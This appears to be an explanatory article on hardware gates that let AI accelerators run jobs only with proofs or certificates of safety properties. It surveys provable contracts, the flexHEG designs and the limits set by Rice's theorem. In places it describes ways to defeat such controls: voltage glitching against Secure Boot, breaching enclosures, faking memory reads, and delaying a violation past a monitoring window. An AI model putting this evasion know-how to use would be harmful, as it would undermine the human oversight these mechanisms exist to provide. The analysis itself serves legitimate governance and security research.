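# Gating AI accelerators on proofs that workloads meet safety properties

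## What it means for a chip to demand a proof

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the large matrix calculations AI models need. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Accelerators run whatever program their owner sends them. Some researchers have proposed chips that would run a job only if it came with a certificate that the job meets stated safety properties. The ideal certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine can check. Nobody appears to operate such a gate on AI accelerators today. Some of the parts, such as signature checks on a chip's built-in software, are routine in ordinary devices, and others exist only as designs.

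The most ambitious version comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They want GPUs that cannot run any code unless it carries a proof that it complies with the GPU's specification, and they compare this restriction to a law of physics, which no software can break. Hardware is an attractive place for such a rule because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues also discuss chips that report their location and chips that stop without a valid licence, whereas a proof gate concerns the content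 of the job.

An operator might, for example, have permission to run one named language model on a server with eight accelerators. It may use the model to answer as many customers' questions as it likes, but it may not load a different model or change this one's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Even this modest rule takes some care to enforce in hardware because of how a job reaches the chip.

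### From Python to the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Part II* of a study of hardware guarantees for AI chips that Meta and several other leading developers define their models in PyTorch, a Python library. The operator's engineers would probably do the same. Their Python program runs on the server's CPU, its ordinary processor. NVIDIA calls the CPU the host and the GPU the device in *Programming Model*, a chapter of its guide to the CUDA software. Every application starts on the host, which copies data into the device's memory, starts code on the device and waits for the results. A function that runs on the device is called a kernel, and starting one is called a launch. A launch starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different data.

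Kernels can be tiny. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* walks through one that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread computes its position in the lists, checks that the position isn't past the end, and adds one pair. The same kernel would work for two columns of a spreadsheet or two slices of a neural network, and a reader couldn't tell from its code which it was adding.

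PyTorch has two ways of getting from Python to kernels. In eager mode, the default, it executes each operation as the program reaches it. In graph mode, software builds the whole compute graph (the operations in the job and the data that pass between them) before anything runs. *How does torch.compile work?* (2025), a post from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, contrasts the two modes and introduces a tool that gives PyTorch some of the benefits of graph mode. The tool captures graphs from ordinary Python code and passes them to a compiler, which, according to PyTorch's *torch.compiler*, turns them into fast code for the accelerator. A gate can examine a captured graph before it runs, but it has to judge an eager program from its source or follow it operation by operation.

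Petrie and Aarne note that a standard graph drawn up beforehand cannot describe the routing in a mixture-of-experts model. Each piece of text passes through only a few parts of the network, and the model selects those parts as it runs.

On NVIDIA chips, the PyTorch compiler relies on Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels. Triton generates PTX, an assembly language for an idealised NVIDIA GPU, and a further step translates PTX into binary code for a real one. That translation can happen long before the job runs or just before it runs, inside the driver, the host software that NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* compares to an operating system for the GPU. The driver caches a binary it has compiled until the next driver upgrade.

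So the instructions the chip executes may not exist yet when the job arrives at the gate, and they may change after an upgrade even if the operator changes nothing. A proof about the PTX applies to those instructions only if the driver translates the PTX correctly. A proof about the binary avoids that dependence, but a binary built for one major hardware version does not run on the next, so the proof would have to be redone for each version.

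Inference means running a finished model. Kernels read the weights, combine them with the user's prompt and write the answer elsewhere in memory. Training runs the model forward in the same way, measures how wrong the output was, and then adjusts the weights. In PyTorch, the program does this by clearing the old gradients, computing new ones (a gradient records how the error would respond to a small change in a weight), and calling the optimizer, which uses them to change the weights. Only the optimizer's step writes new weights. The earlier steps consist largely of matrix multiplications much like those of inference.

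For the eight-accelerator server, "may not change its weights" therefore means that the host writes the weights to memory once, when it loads the model, and no kernel may write to that memory afterward.

### The gate as a rule

Call the workload W. It comprises everything the job asks of the accelerators: programs, weights, input data and communication. Call the specification, the exact statement of what must hold, S, and the certificate C. The gate is then a single rule:

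*run W only if check(W, C, S) = accept*

Here *check* is the checker, a small trusted program or circuit. The rule is useful only if the checker is sound, meaning that whenever it accepts, W satisfies S. The checker need not accept every W that satisfies S. A harmless job without a certificate does not run, and the operator is responsible for producing one.

On the example server, S has two clauses: the weights in memory must match the named model, and no later instruction may overwrite them. The gate can check the first by computing a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all. The second is harder to check because prompts keep arriving after the gate has opened. A proof can cover every possible prompt, while testing the program on a million prompts would not show what happens on the next one.

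The host also keeps launching kernels throughout the job, so inspection at the start is not enough, and later launches must also match what the checker approved. When a developer declares a graph in advance, Petrie and Aarne propose analysing all of it before execution and then verifying that the chip's work matches it.

The arrangement is plausible because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of length 100. A program can check a single candidate by reading it through and confirming each step. Tegmark and Omohundro cite MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length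 of the proof. The search also shrinks if a proof of length 2n splits into two separate parts of length n, because the number of candidates drops from 2^(2n) to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, that is a drop from about 10^30 to about 2 × 10^15.

The operator, who wants the job to run, can therefore do the harder work of producing the proof. The operator can use any tool for this, even an AI system that nobody trusts, because the checker will reject a faulty proof. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. They conceded in 2023 that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the level they needed, but hoped that one soon would. Checking takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but a proof about a real AI job could be very long.

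Anyone who relies on the gate still has to trust several things. The checker is the least worrying, because it is only 300 lines long and people can read it. The specification, S, is more troublesome. Suppose S forbids writes to the memory that holds the named model's weights. A job could copy the weights to an empty region, train the copy, and still comply with S. A better S would also restrict copies, but it would be harder to write and harder to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions.

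A proof about a program depends on a mathematical description of the hardware, and the guarantee does not hold wherever the real chip differs from that description. NVIDIA promises that differences in how GPUs physically work do not affect software that follows its programming model. A proof that assumed this would depend on NVIDIA's promise being true. Sabotage is a worse possibility. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They list developing a rigorous framework for hardware among the unsolved problems.

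### Proofs, signatures and receipts

Tegmark and Omohundro would let hardware check digital signatures and cryptographic proofs as well as proofs about code. These certificates support quite different conclusions.

A proof about the program exists before the program runs and covers every run that the specification describes. It does not matter who wrote the proof. A developer could attach the proof to accelerator code using a technique known as proof-carrying code.

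A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved one exact file. Devices with Secure Boot, for example, start only firmware (a device's built-in low-level software) that the manufacturer has signed. On the example server, an authority could study the operator's program, conclude that it leaves the weights alone, and sign the hashes of the program and the model. This works even for properties that nobody can state formally. But the chip confirms only the approval, so it still runs the job if the authority made a mistake or a thief took its key.

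A receipt is evidence of what a chip has already run. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, secret keys inside the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. Cryptographic proofs of computation serve the same purpose with less reliance on trusted hardware, by providing mathematical evidence that a stated program produced the result.

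A receipt for a finished job comes too late to stop that job, but it can be a condition for running the next one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's permission to operate only after auditors have seen evidence of compliant use.

### Where a gate could sit

A gate could sit at several points between Python code and the chip. Petrie and Aarne survey these points for flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposed design in which an auxiliary processor monitors an accelerator and can block it. The table summarizes their April 2025 assessment.

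| Position | What a gate there could read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or other host software | The program, its graph and the kernels on their way to the chip | The operator can run different software |
| Firmware on the accelerator's existing processors | The chip's internal state, including memory | Needs the manufacturer's help; outsiders cannot easily audit it |
| Network card | Traffic between servers; accelerator memory through direct reads | A skilled attacker may be able to fake the memory reads |
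| Accelerator memory | Weights and intermediate results | Current memory has little or no processing ability of its own |
| Server management module | Power use; possibly accelerator memory | Lies off the main data path, so false readings are easier to supply |
| New circuitry on the accelerator chip | Signals inside the chip | Takes years to design and deploy |

A job is easiest to interpret in host software, where the model's structure is still explicit, but a gate there is also the easiest to remove. Petrie and Aarne conclude that software backed by secure hardware could let outsiders verify how a chip was used but could not prevent other uses. Firmware is harder to replace, though an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat Secure Boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the instant it checks the signature. Deep in the hardware, a job is hard to interpret because a single accelerator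 may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications whatever the larger job is.

For outside developers who want to build a gate, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which sits on the main route between servers and which data-centre owners can replace. The card suits large training clusters better than a single eight-accelerator server, where the accelerators would normally exchange data over direct links that bypass the card. On NVIDIA's H100, those links carry roughly 900 gigabytes per second, against 128 on the path toward the wider network. In such a server, the card would handle mostly prompts and answers. To get any information about the weights, it would have to read the accelerators' memory and rely on the results not being falsified.

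A gate in or next to that memory could check for overwriting directly. But when a model is split across eight accelerators, each typically holds only part of the weights. The specification would need a separate fingerprint for each part, or the gates would have to exchange results before any of them could confirm that the model is the permitted one.

New circuitry on the accelerator itself would give the best access and the strongest protection against tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such circuitry would replace other chips in frontier AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work.

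## The proposals, from provable contracts to flexible hardware guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to control many kinds of dangerous machines, including GPUs. The flexHEG researchers focus on AI chips, and their main concern is whether rival governments could trust the same device. Both projects initially envisioned a chip that would enforce its rules without outside help, but the flexHEG researchers have since concluded that a first version probably couldn't do this.

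### Provable contracts

In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, each dangerous machine operates under a provable contract. Before the machine takes an action, such as a drone taking off or a GPU starting a job, secure hardware checks that the action complies with a formal specification. The idea generalizes blockchain smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction only if coded conditions hold. A provable contract would make a breach physically impossible, rather than leaving courts to punish it afterward as they do with ordinary contracts.

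Somebody has to be able to change the contracts, so the proposal includes provable meta-contracts, which are formal rules about how people may write or amend other contracts. A meta-contract might specify a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law. The highest-level meta-contract might encode basic human values. These are much harder to state formally than a rule that seven of ten named parties must sign an amendment, and a mistake at that level would affect every machine under it.

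Hardware under a provable contract counts as provably compliant. One example is a GPU that can run only proof-carrying code. Developers could build such code from separately proven packages and functions, so they should not have to prove a whole program again after a small change.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems first discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as code with proofs. Industry would adopt a global standard under which powerful hardware and operating systems run only such code, with specifications that match the risk. They expect that the powerful programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, which would be a major departure from current practice because AI accelerators now mostly run neural networks.

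They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicizes the attack with automated accounts. Provable contracts could stop the plan at several points. The design software would release only designs that were provably safe for humans, GPUs would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesizers and drones would not operate without proofs of their own. Chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked the checks. The GPU's check would therefore not have to block every dangerous step by itself. But each of these machines needs its own specification, and "safe for humans" is a claim about human bodies, which is far harder to formalize than a rule about writing to memory.

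Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They say control of the chip sector could also limit how fast frontier AI advances. They consider weaker protection inadequate because a hostile AI will very likely find and exploit a flaw in any system that hasn't been proven safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the result to drug approval. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must convince experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it meets safety standards. A company with a potentially harmful AI system would likewise have to prove that the system meets standards society has agreed on. The law would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that their chips run nothing without such a proof. They expect this to draw industry money into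 AI safety, as the FDA's existence draws money into clinical trials.

The comparison works well for the burden of proof, which falls on the company in both cases, but less well for the proof itself. FDA reviewers judge evidence from a sample of patients, and they can weigh a side effect against a benefit or ask for another study. A proof checker can only accept or reject a derivation about a specification written beforehand, so the specification would have to include all the judgement that reviewers exercise case by case.

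### Dalrymple's original vision

David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, came up with the original concept of flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a project overview he co-wrote, describes the concept in retrospect. Several states would agree on a set of rules, and a device attached to each AI chip would enforce them automatically. Anyone could read the rules, and the states could update them. The device would have no software bugs, and nobody could tamper with it.

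Because the device would do all the checking itself, it would never have to report to an authority. Governments would have assurance that everyone was following the rules without needing to know who owned a chip or where it was, so owners would keep their privacy. To stop governments from adding surveillance later, the rules would also limit what future rules could contain. For instance, an update that made chips report on their owners would be invalid. These limits serve the same purpose as Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts.

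A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), turned the vision into engineering requirements. It argues for preventing violations because penalties might be pointless after an AI catastrophe. The first of its two main requirements is that nobody can bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the chip permanently inoperable. The second is that decision-makers can change the rules without changing the hardware, so the device needs a general-purpose processor that can run whatever checks they later devise.

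The flexHEG processor could run any test of compliance, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's checker accepts only proofs. For example, the processor might examine a job's compute graph in advance, add up the floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit for counting training compute), and refuse the job if the total exceeded a limit. The drawback of this flexibility is that a faulty test can let a forbidden job through.

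The memo also describes sensors and connections that would supply the processor with data, parts that would detect tampering and disable the chip, and a power source that would keep everything working if someone unplugged the hardware. One suggested fail-safe uses nanothermite, which releases intense heat when it ignites. A powered circuit would prevent ignition, so cutting the power would destroy the chip. The memo rates the technologies between 2 and 6 on a standard technology readiness scale, and the goal was to bring them all to at least 7. It presents flexHEG as a way to avoid central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

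Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, published a fuller design the same month in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). No device would send information out without its owner's permission and review. Owners could compile updates from public source code and install them on chips with no internet connection. But to keep the rules current, a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so. Petrie and colleagues recognized that this could force owners to accept ever harsher rules, so they suggested requiring a quorum of parties to approve each update and letting chips always fall back on a permanent minimal ruleset.

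### The design of 2025

ARIA commissioned a longer study, published in three parts in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the use of these guarantees between states. In the proposed design, a guarantee processor monitors each accelerator, and a secure enclosure surrounds both chips to prevent tampering.

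The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and its designers can publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Outsiders could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne would still like the processor to be as fast as one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it can repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers.

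Governments that distrust each other could each supply a processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which two rival blocs build chips to the same specification and the device locks if the chips' outputs differ. A backdoor in one chip would then be useless unless the other chip had it too. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could remain viable even if this raised the security overhead from 5 to 10 percent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, though each could add its own enclosure around the other's.

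The enclosure is the weaker component. Manufacturers have used similar enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic chips. A common design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which makes the device wipe its secret keys. A flexHEG enclosure could also wreck the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into it. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne judged that a state probably could, although they found the cost per chip hard to estimate. That cost matters because if each chip took weeks of laboratory work, an attacker would struggle to free the thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs.

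AI chips are also harder to seal than cryptographic ones. They give off far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would run 42 °C hotter than the outside of the copper. AI chips also break down. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 NVIDIA H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Technicians can't repair a chip inside an enclosure that must stay shut, but a data centre could replace a small enclosure whole or buy a large one with spare chips inside.

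Even a perfectly protected guarantee processor needs reliable information about what the accelerator is doing. If the accelerator supplies that information itself, the guarantee depends on its reports being accurate. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component that sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator and can read or block this traffic. The guarantee processor then depends much less on the accelerator's internal design and security, so designers could adapt the same interlock to different chips.

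The interlock also controls which other chips the accelerator can exchange data with. In the example server, each of the eight accelerators could have an interlock, and the rules could limit a job to those eight. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, in a local table or from an outside authority. It then generates a random session key, encrypts that key so that only the listed devices can recover it, and uses the key to encrypt everything its accelerator sends. If the operator wired in a ninth accelerator, that chip couldn't read the data it received.

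This control matters because one chip's work reveals little about the larger job. Guarantee processors can also send each other records of how much computation went into each piece of data, which lets them total the computation for a job that runs on many chips.

An interlock next to an accelerator's memory could monitor the most data, but it would have to keep up with all of it. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, more than 20 times what it can send toward the wider network. The network card, Petrie and Aarne's choice for outside developers, carries far less traffic, so an interlock there could monitor less.

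The guarantee processor still needs a way to judge the evidence the interlock supplies. In the method that Petrie and Aarne most want researchers to develop, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor verifies these declarations, for instance by recomputing a sample of results, and builds up a compute graph, which it periodically checks for compliance with the rules. This is more like auditing a job as it runs than proving beforehand that it complies, so if the processor discovers a violation halfway through, it can stop only the rest of the job.

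### Why the original vision gave way

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of Dalrymple's original vision were probably technically and politically infeasible, at least for the first versions.

A chip can observe a computation but not the intentions behind it. For example, a job that searches a computer system for security flaws may look the same whether its owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule forbidding all such searches would also stop the people who do repairs. Other properties are technical, but many of the things people mean when they call a frontier model safe aren't defined precisely enough for a device to test automatically, especially when the developer is trying to fool the test.

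Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme has the same problem, because only a precise statement can be proved. Narrower rules, such as "No kernel may write to this model's weights", work better because they have an exact meaning and don't depend on anyone's motives.

If the device can't settle a question by itself, some authority has to, and that authority needs information. In that case, the system can't provide the complete automation or complete privacy that was promised.

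The original vision also required the checks, the update process and the physical protection to be essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before it had been widely used. Early devices would probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a registry of where the chips are and who owns them. Eight months earlier, the memo had offered flexHEG as a way to avoid both inspections and registries.

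Limits on future rules faced a similar problem. A device can't reject an update for adding a backdoor or a kill switch unless it has an exact definition of each. Designers would need a formal rule language general enough to handle new problems and simple enough for people to reason about. The lowest layer of firmware would have to enforce the limits, and since nobody could ever update that layer, its designers would have to get it right the first time. Even then, Petrie and colleagues saw little guarantee that the people with the power to set the rules would choose to accept these limits.

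Even if the device worked flawlessly, governments might object to a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Such a ruleset might also be less stable than an agreement under which states only verify each other's behaviour. Automatic enforcement would not bind every state permanently, because a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without flexHEG.

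Like the original, the 2025 version has a design open to inspection, rules that can be updated, and basic functions that don't rely on reporting to anyone. But enforcement on the device is now one option among several. An owner could instead use the device to produce verifiable claims, for example that training a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. The owner would decide whether to send the claim, although a government might require them to.

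An owner could also make a binding commitment by accepting a set of rules that even the owner cannot remove for a fixed period, and letting others verify that the rules are in force. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG would best honour the spirit of the original vision if it were used for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and had no mechanism for forced updates.

Unlike a gate, a device that only verifies would run a forbidden job, but the owner would have no valid evidence of compliance to show afterward. Verification also demands less of the enclosure, which only has to reveal that someone opened it, whereas an enclosure that protects a gate has to disable the accelerator before an intruder can disable the gate.

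### Time, money and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and frontier developers might keep using that hardware for years afterward. Circuitry inside the accelerator would almost certainly miss that date. Manufacturers might need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading chip designs, which Petrie and Aarne call a rough estimate. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis they cite from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Together, the two delays add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years.

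If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the range would run from about the end of 2028 to early 2033. It would take longer if growth in computing capacity slowed, because the old chips would then remain a large share of the total for longer.

Retrofitting could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could happen within 2 to 4 years if the parts fit easily into existing servers or new firmware is enough. Otherwise it would have to wait for the manufacturers. They outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with projects on the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the logging of compute graphs and the automated checks. Their estimates for these projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system. They aim for an enclosure that reveals tampering, so the programme's first product would suit verification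 better than enforcement.

Petrie and colleagues expect commercial demand to help, because AI companies already want hardware that protects their models from theft. An early system might combine existing encryption features with a custom network card, locks, seals and cameras. Governments could later require such systems in certain data centres. An international agreement would come last, after ordinary use had exposed the major flaws.

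The memo predicted that a concerted effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It invited proposals and said that funders were expected to open calls soon, but it offered no money. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept they were building from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They offered it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements.

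The following April, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use. These readings are hard to falsify without physical modifications and can help identify the type of job a chip is running. They would not show whether the job had left a particular model's weights unchanged.

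## Which properties of a program can be proven

Proving that a job leaves a model's weights unchanged requires reasoning about the job's code, and some properties of code are much easier to prove than others. The properties a gate might require can be ranked roughly by difficulty, but a property that is usually easy to prove can take more work in a tangled program than a harder one in a simple program.

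### From memory safety to architecture

Suppose the job on the server with eight accelerators has separate memory regions for weights, prompts, answers and scratch work. Each property below must hold for every prompt a customer could send.

Memory safety is the easiest property to prove. It means that every read and write falls inside memory that belongs to the job. The list-adding kernel described earlier is memory-safe because each thread checks that its position isn't past the end before it touches the lists. The proof can consider each access separately, along with the condition that guards it. Type safety, a related property, means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro name it as an original application of proof-carrying code. Memory safety doesn't protect the weights, because they are in the job's own memory.

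Termination means that every kernel finishes and every answer ends. The usual proof identifies a quantity that shrinks with each pass through a loop and can't fall below zero, such as the number of list entries still to process. Programmers often have to help with the proof. For example, Dafny, a programming language that Tegmark and Omohundro mention, has tools that check code against a specification, but in complex cases programmers must supply hints about when a loop ends and what stays true on each pass. Termination is harder to prove for a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. The code alone can't guarantee that the model will produce the marker, because that depends on the weights. The proof is easy if the program also stops after a fixed number of tokens, such as 4,000.

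An upper bound on operations also requires arithmetic. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes about 2mkn FLOP, because each of the mn entries in the result needs k multiplications and about as many additions. Multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a single column of inputs therefore takes about 34 million FLOP. To bound an answer of up to 4,000 tokens, the operator adds up the FLOP for every kernel used to produce one token, taking each kernel at its largest possible size, and multiplies the total by 4,000. Jobs that span many servers also need a way to combine the counts from each server.

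Under the rule about weights, the job may not write to the weights' region of memory once the model has loaded. This property resembles memory safety with a smaller set of permitted addresses, but it is harder to prove because a kernel usually receives the addresses of its data only when the host launches it. The list-adding kernel writes its sums to whatever address the host supplies, so a proof about its code can establish only that the weights are safe provided that the output list doesn't overlap them. The gate has to check for overlap at every launch and whenever the host copies data directly into the accelerators' memory.

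To catch a job that trains a copy of the weights instead, the specification has to restrict where data may flow. One precise version requires two runs to give the same answer if they receive the same current prompt, use the same random numbers, and differ only in the prompts they received before. A job would break this rule if it learned from earlier prompts or leaked one customer's prompt to another. An ongoing conversation could comply if the customer's software resent the earlier messages with each new one.

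Data-flow rules are harder to prove than rules that forbid an operation, because a violation may be visible only when runs are compared. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured the difference by running all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions on a toy machine. Methods that never gave a wrong verdict certified 98.2 percent of the programs as safe, meaning that they never performed one forbidden operation. The methods certified only 42.6 percent of the programs whose true status was known as confidential, meaning that their output didn't depend on a secret. Real kernels are far longer, so these percentages don't carry over to them.

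Conformity to a declared architecture is the hardest property. It requires that, for every prompt and every possible set of weights, the program gives the same output as the compute graph the operator declared. The trouble is that the program may look very different from the graph. For instance, the operator may split a large matrix among the accelerators, have each compute part of a product, and add up the parts. With two accelerators, the proof that this changes nothing is a line of algebra:

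*A·x = A₁·x₁ + A₂·x₂*

Here A₁ and A₂ are the left and right halves of the matrix A, and x₁ and x₂ are the top and bottom halves of the input x.

A real model needs many such steps. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) proposes finding them with equality saturation. This method takes one graph for a single device and another for the distributed version, then repeatedly applies known identities, grouping all the expressions that must be equal. If the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group, the graphs compute the same thing.

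*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, a tool that checks whether a distributed training plan is mathematically equivalent to a specified model. It works in stages and shrinks the dimensions of the data to handle frontier models. Implementations of a model in different frameworks are harder to compare, partly because they may contain opaque kernels.

Engineers want these tools mainly to catch honest mistakes. An operator trying to get past a gate could run something other than the graph the tool examined. The identities also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so two equivalent graphs can give slightly different answers. An architecture doesn't specify the weights, so the specification also needs their hash, and proving how a model with those weights will behave is a separate problem.

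### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, seems to rule out proving most properties of programs. It concerns properties of what a program computes. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains, a general procedure can decide such a property only if it is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does. For example, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and correctly decide whether it computes n + 1 from n (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025).

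The weight rule has the same problem. For any computation M, we can write a program that runs M in scratch memory and overwrites the first weight if M ever finishes. This program obeys the rule exactly when M never finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given program obeys the rule could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

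Pérez-Acle gives a concrete example of M, which searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18. The program would pass any test that people could practically run, but proving it harmless would also prove the conjecture.

*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) lists "the machine leaves this part of the memory untouched" among the properties that are undecidable by Rice's theorem. Strictly, the theorem applies only if the memory's contents count as part of the program's result, but the construction with M reaches the same conclusion without the theorem. A checker can decide whether a program's text follows certain rules, such as whether a kernel contains any write instructions, by reading it. Some questions about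 a program's actions are also decidable. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which can be decided by running it for seven steps.

The theorem is also less of a problem for a gate than it may seem, because it concerns arbitrary programs and an operator submits a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The operator can also write the program in a way that makes the proof easier. People did this for seL4, a small operating-system core, although Tegmark and Omohundro say it took a gargantuan effort.

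Nor does a gate have to give the right answer about every program, because it can refuse harmless ones. Pérez-Acle expresses the requirement as

*O ⊆ A ⊆ P*

where P is the set of all compliant programs, A is the set the gate admits, and O is the set it has a duty to admit. If O had to include all of P, the gate would face the impossible task. If O contains only programs in some recognisable, provable form, the task can be easy. The eBPF verifier, which vets small extensions to an operating system, works on this principle. It admits the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

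Every sound checker will fail to certify some safe programs. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. If the checker accepted a certificate for this program, the program would eventually find it and do the forbidden thing, so the checker would be wrong. A sound checker therefore accepts no such certificate, and the program searches forever without doing harm. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

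Such cases seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs for a toy machine and found that 1.6 percent of those with a known status were unsafe. Watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. That is reassuring about accidental violations, but an operator who wanted to evade the gate could delay the violation until step 129.

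### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on a different theorem to argue that safety requires proofs. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in all models has a proof. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may well find.

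The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. A model here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. When a statement has no proof, the theorem guarantees only that the statement fails in some model, which may not be the one that describes the machine. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but doesn't follow from the axioms. On a computer with unlimited memory, the Goldbach program would then never misbehave, even though its safety couldn't be proven from the axioms. The conjecture would fail only in a model with infinitely large "numbers" that no real search could reach.

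The claim holds for any finite machine with an exact description, and proving this doesn't require Gödel's theorem. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so in principle someone could start from the permitted initial states and list every state the machine can reach under any input. If the list includes a violation, it shows how to cause one, and otherwise the list is a proof of safety. In a later online reply, Omohundro wrote that the theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that holds for a system. That statement is too strong unless the system is required to be finite.

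Even when a program's memory is finite, a proof that checks every possible state one by one is usually too long to be practical. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. Practical proofs reason about large sets of states together. For example, to show that every write lands in scratch memory, the operator may need only one short argument for each write instruction, however much memory there is.

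Not every true property is known to have such a shortcut. Under standard assumptions, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of state must take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them. One such program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any early verdict is wrong. A certificate would help the checker, but proving that every safe program has one that is short and quick to check would settle an open question in complexity theory.

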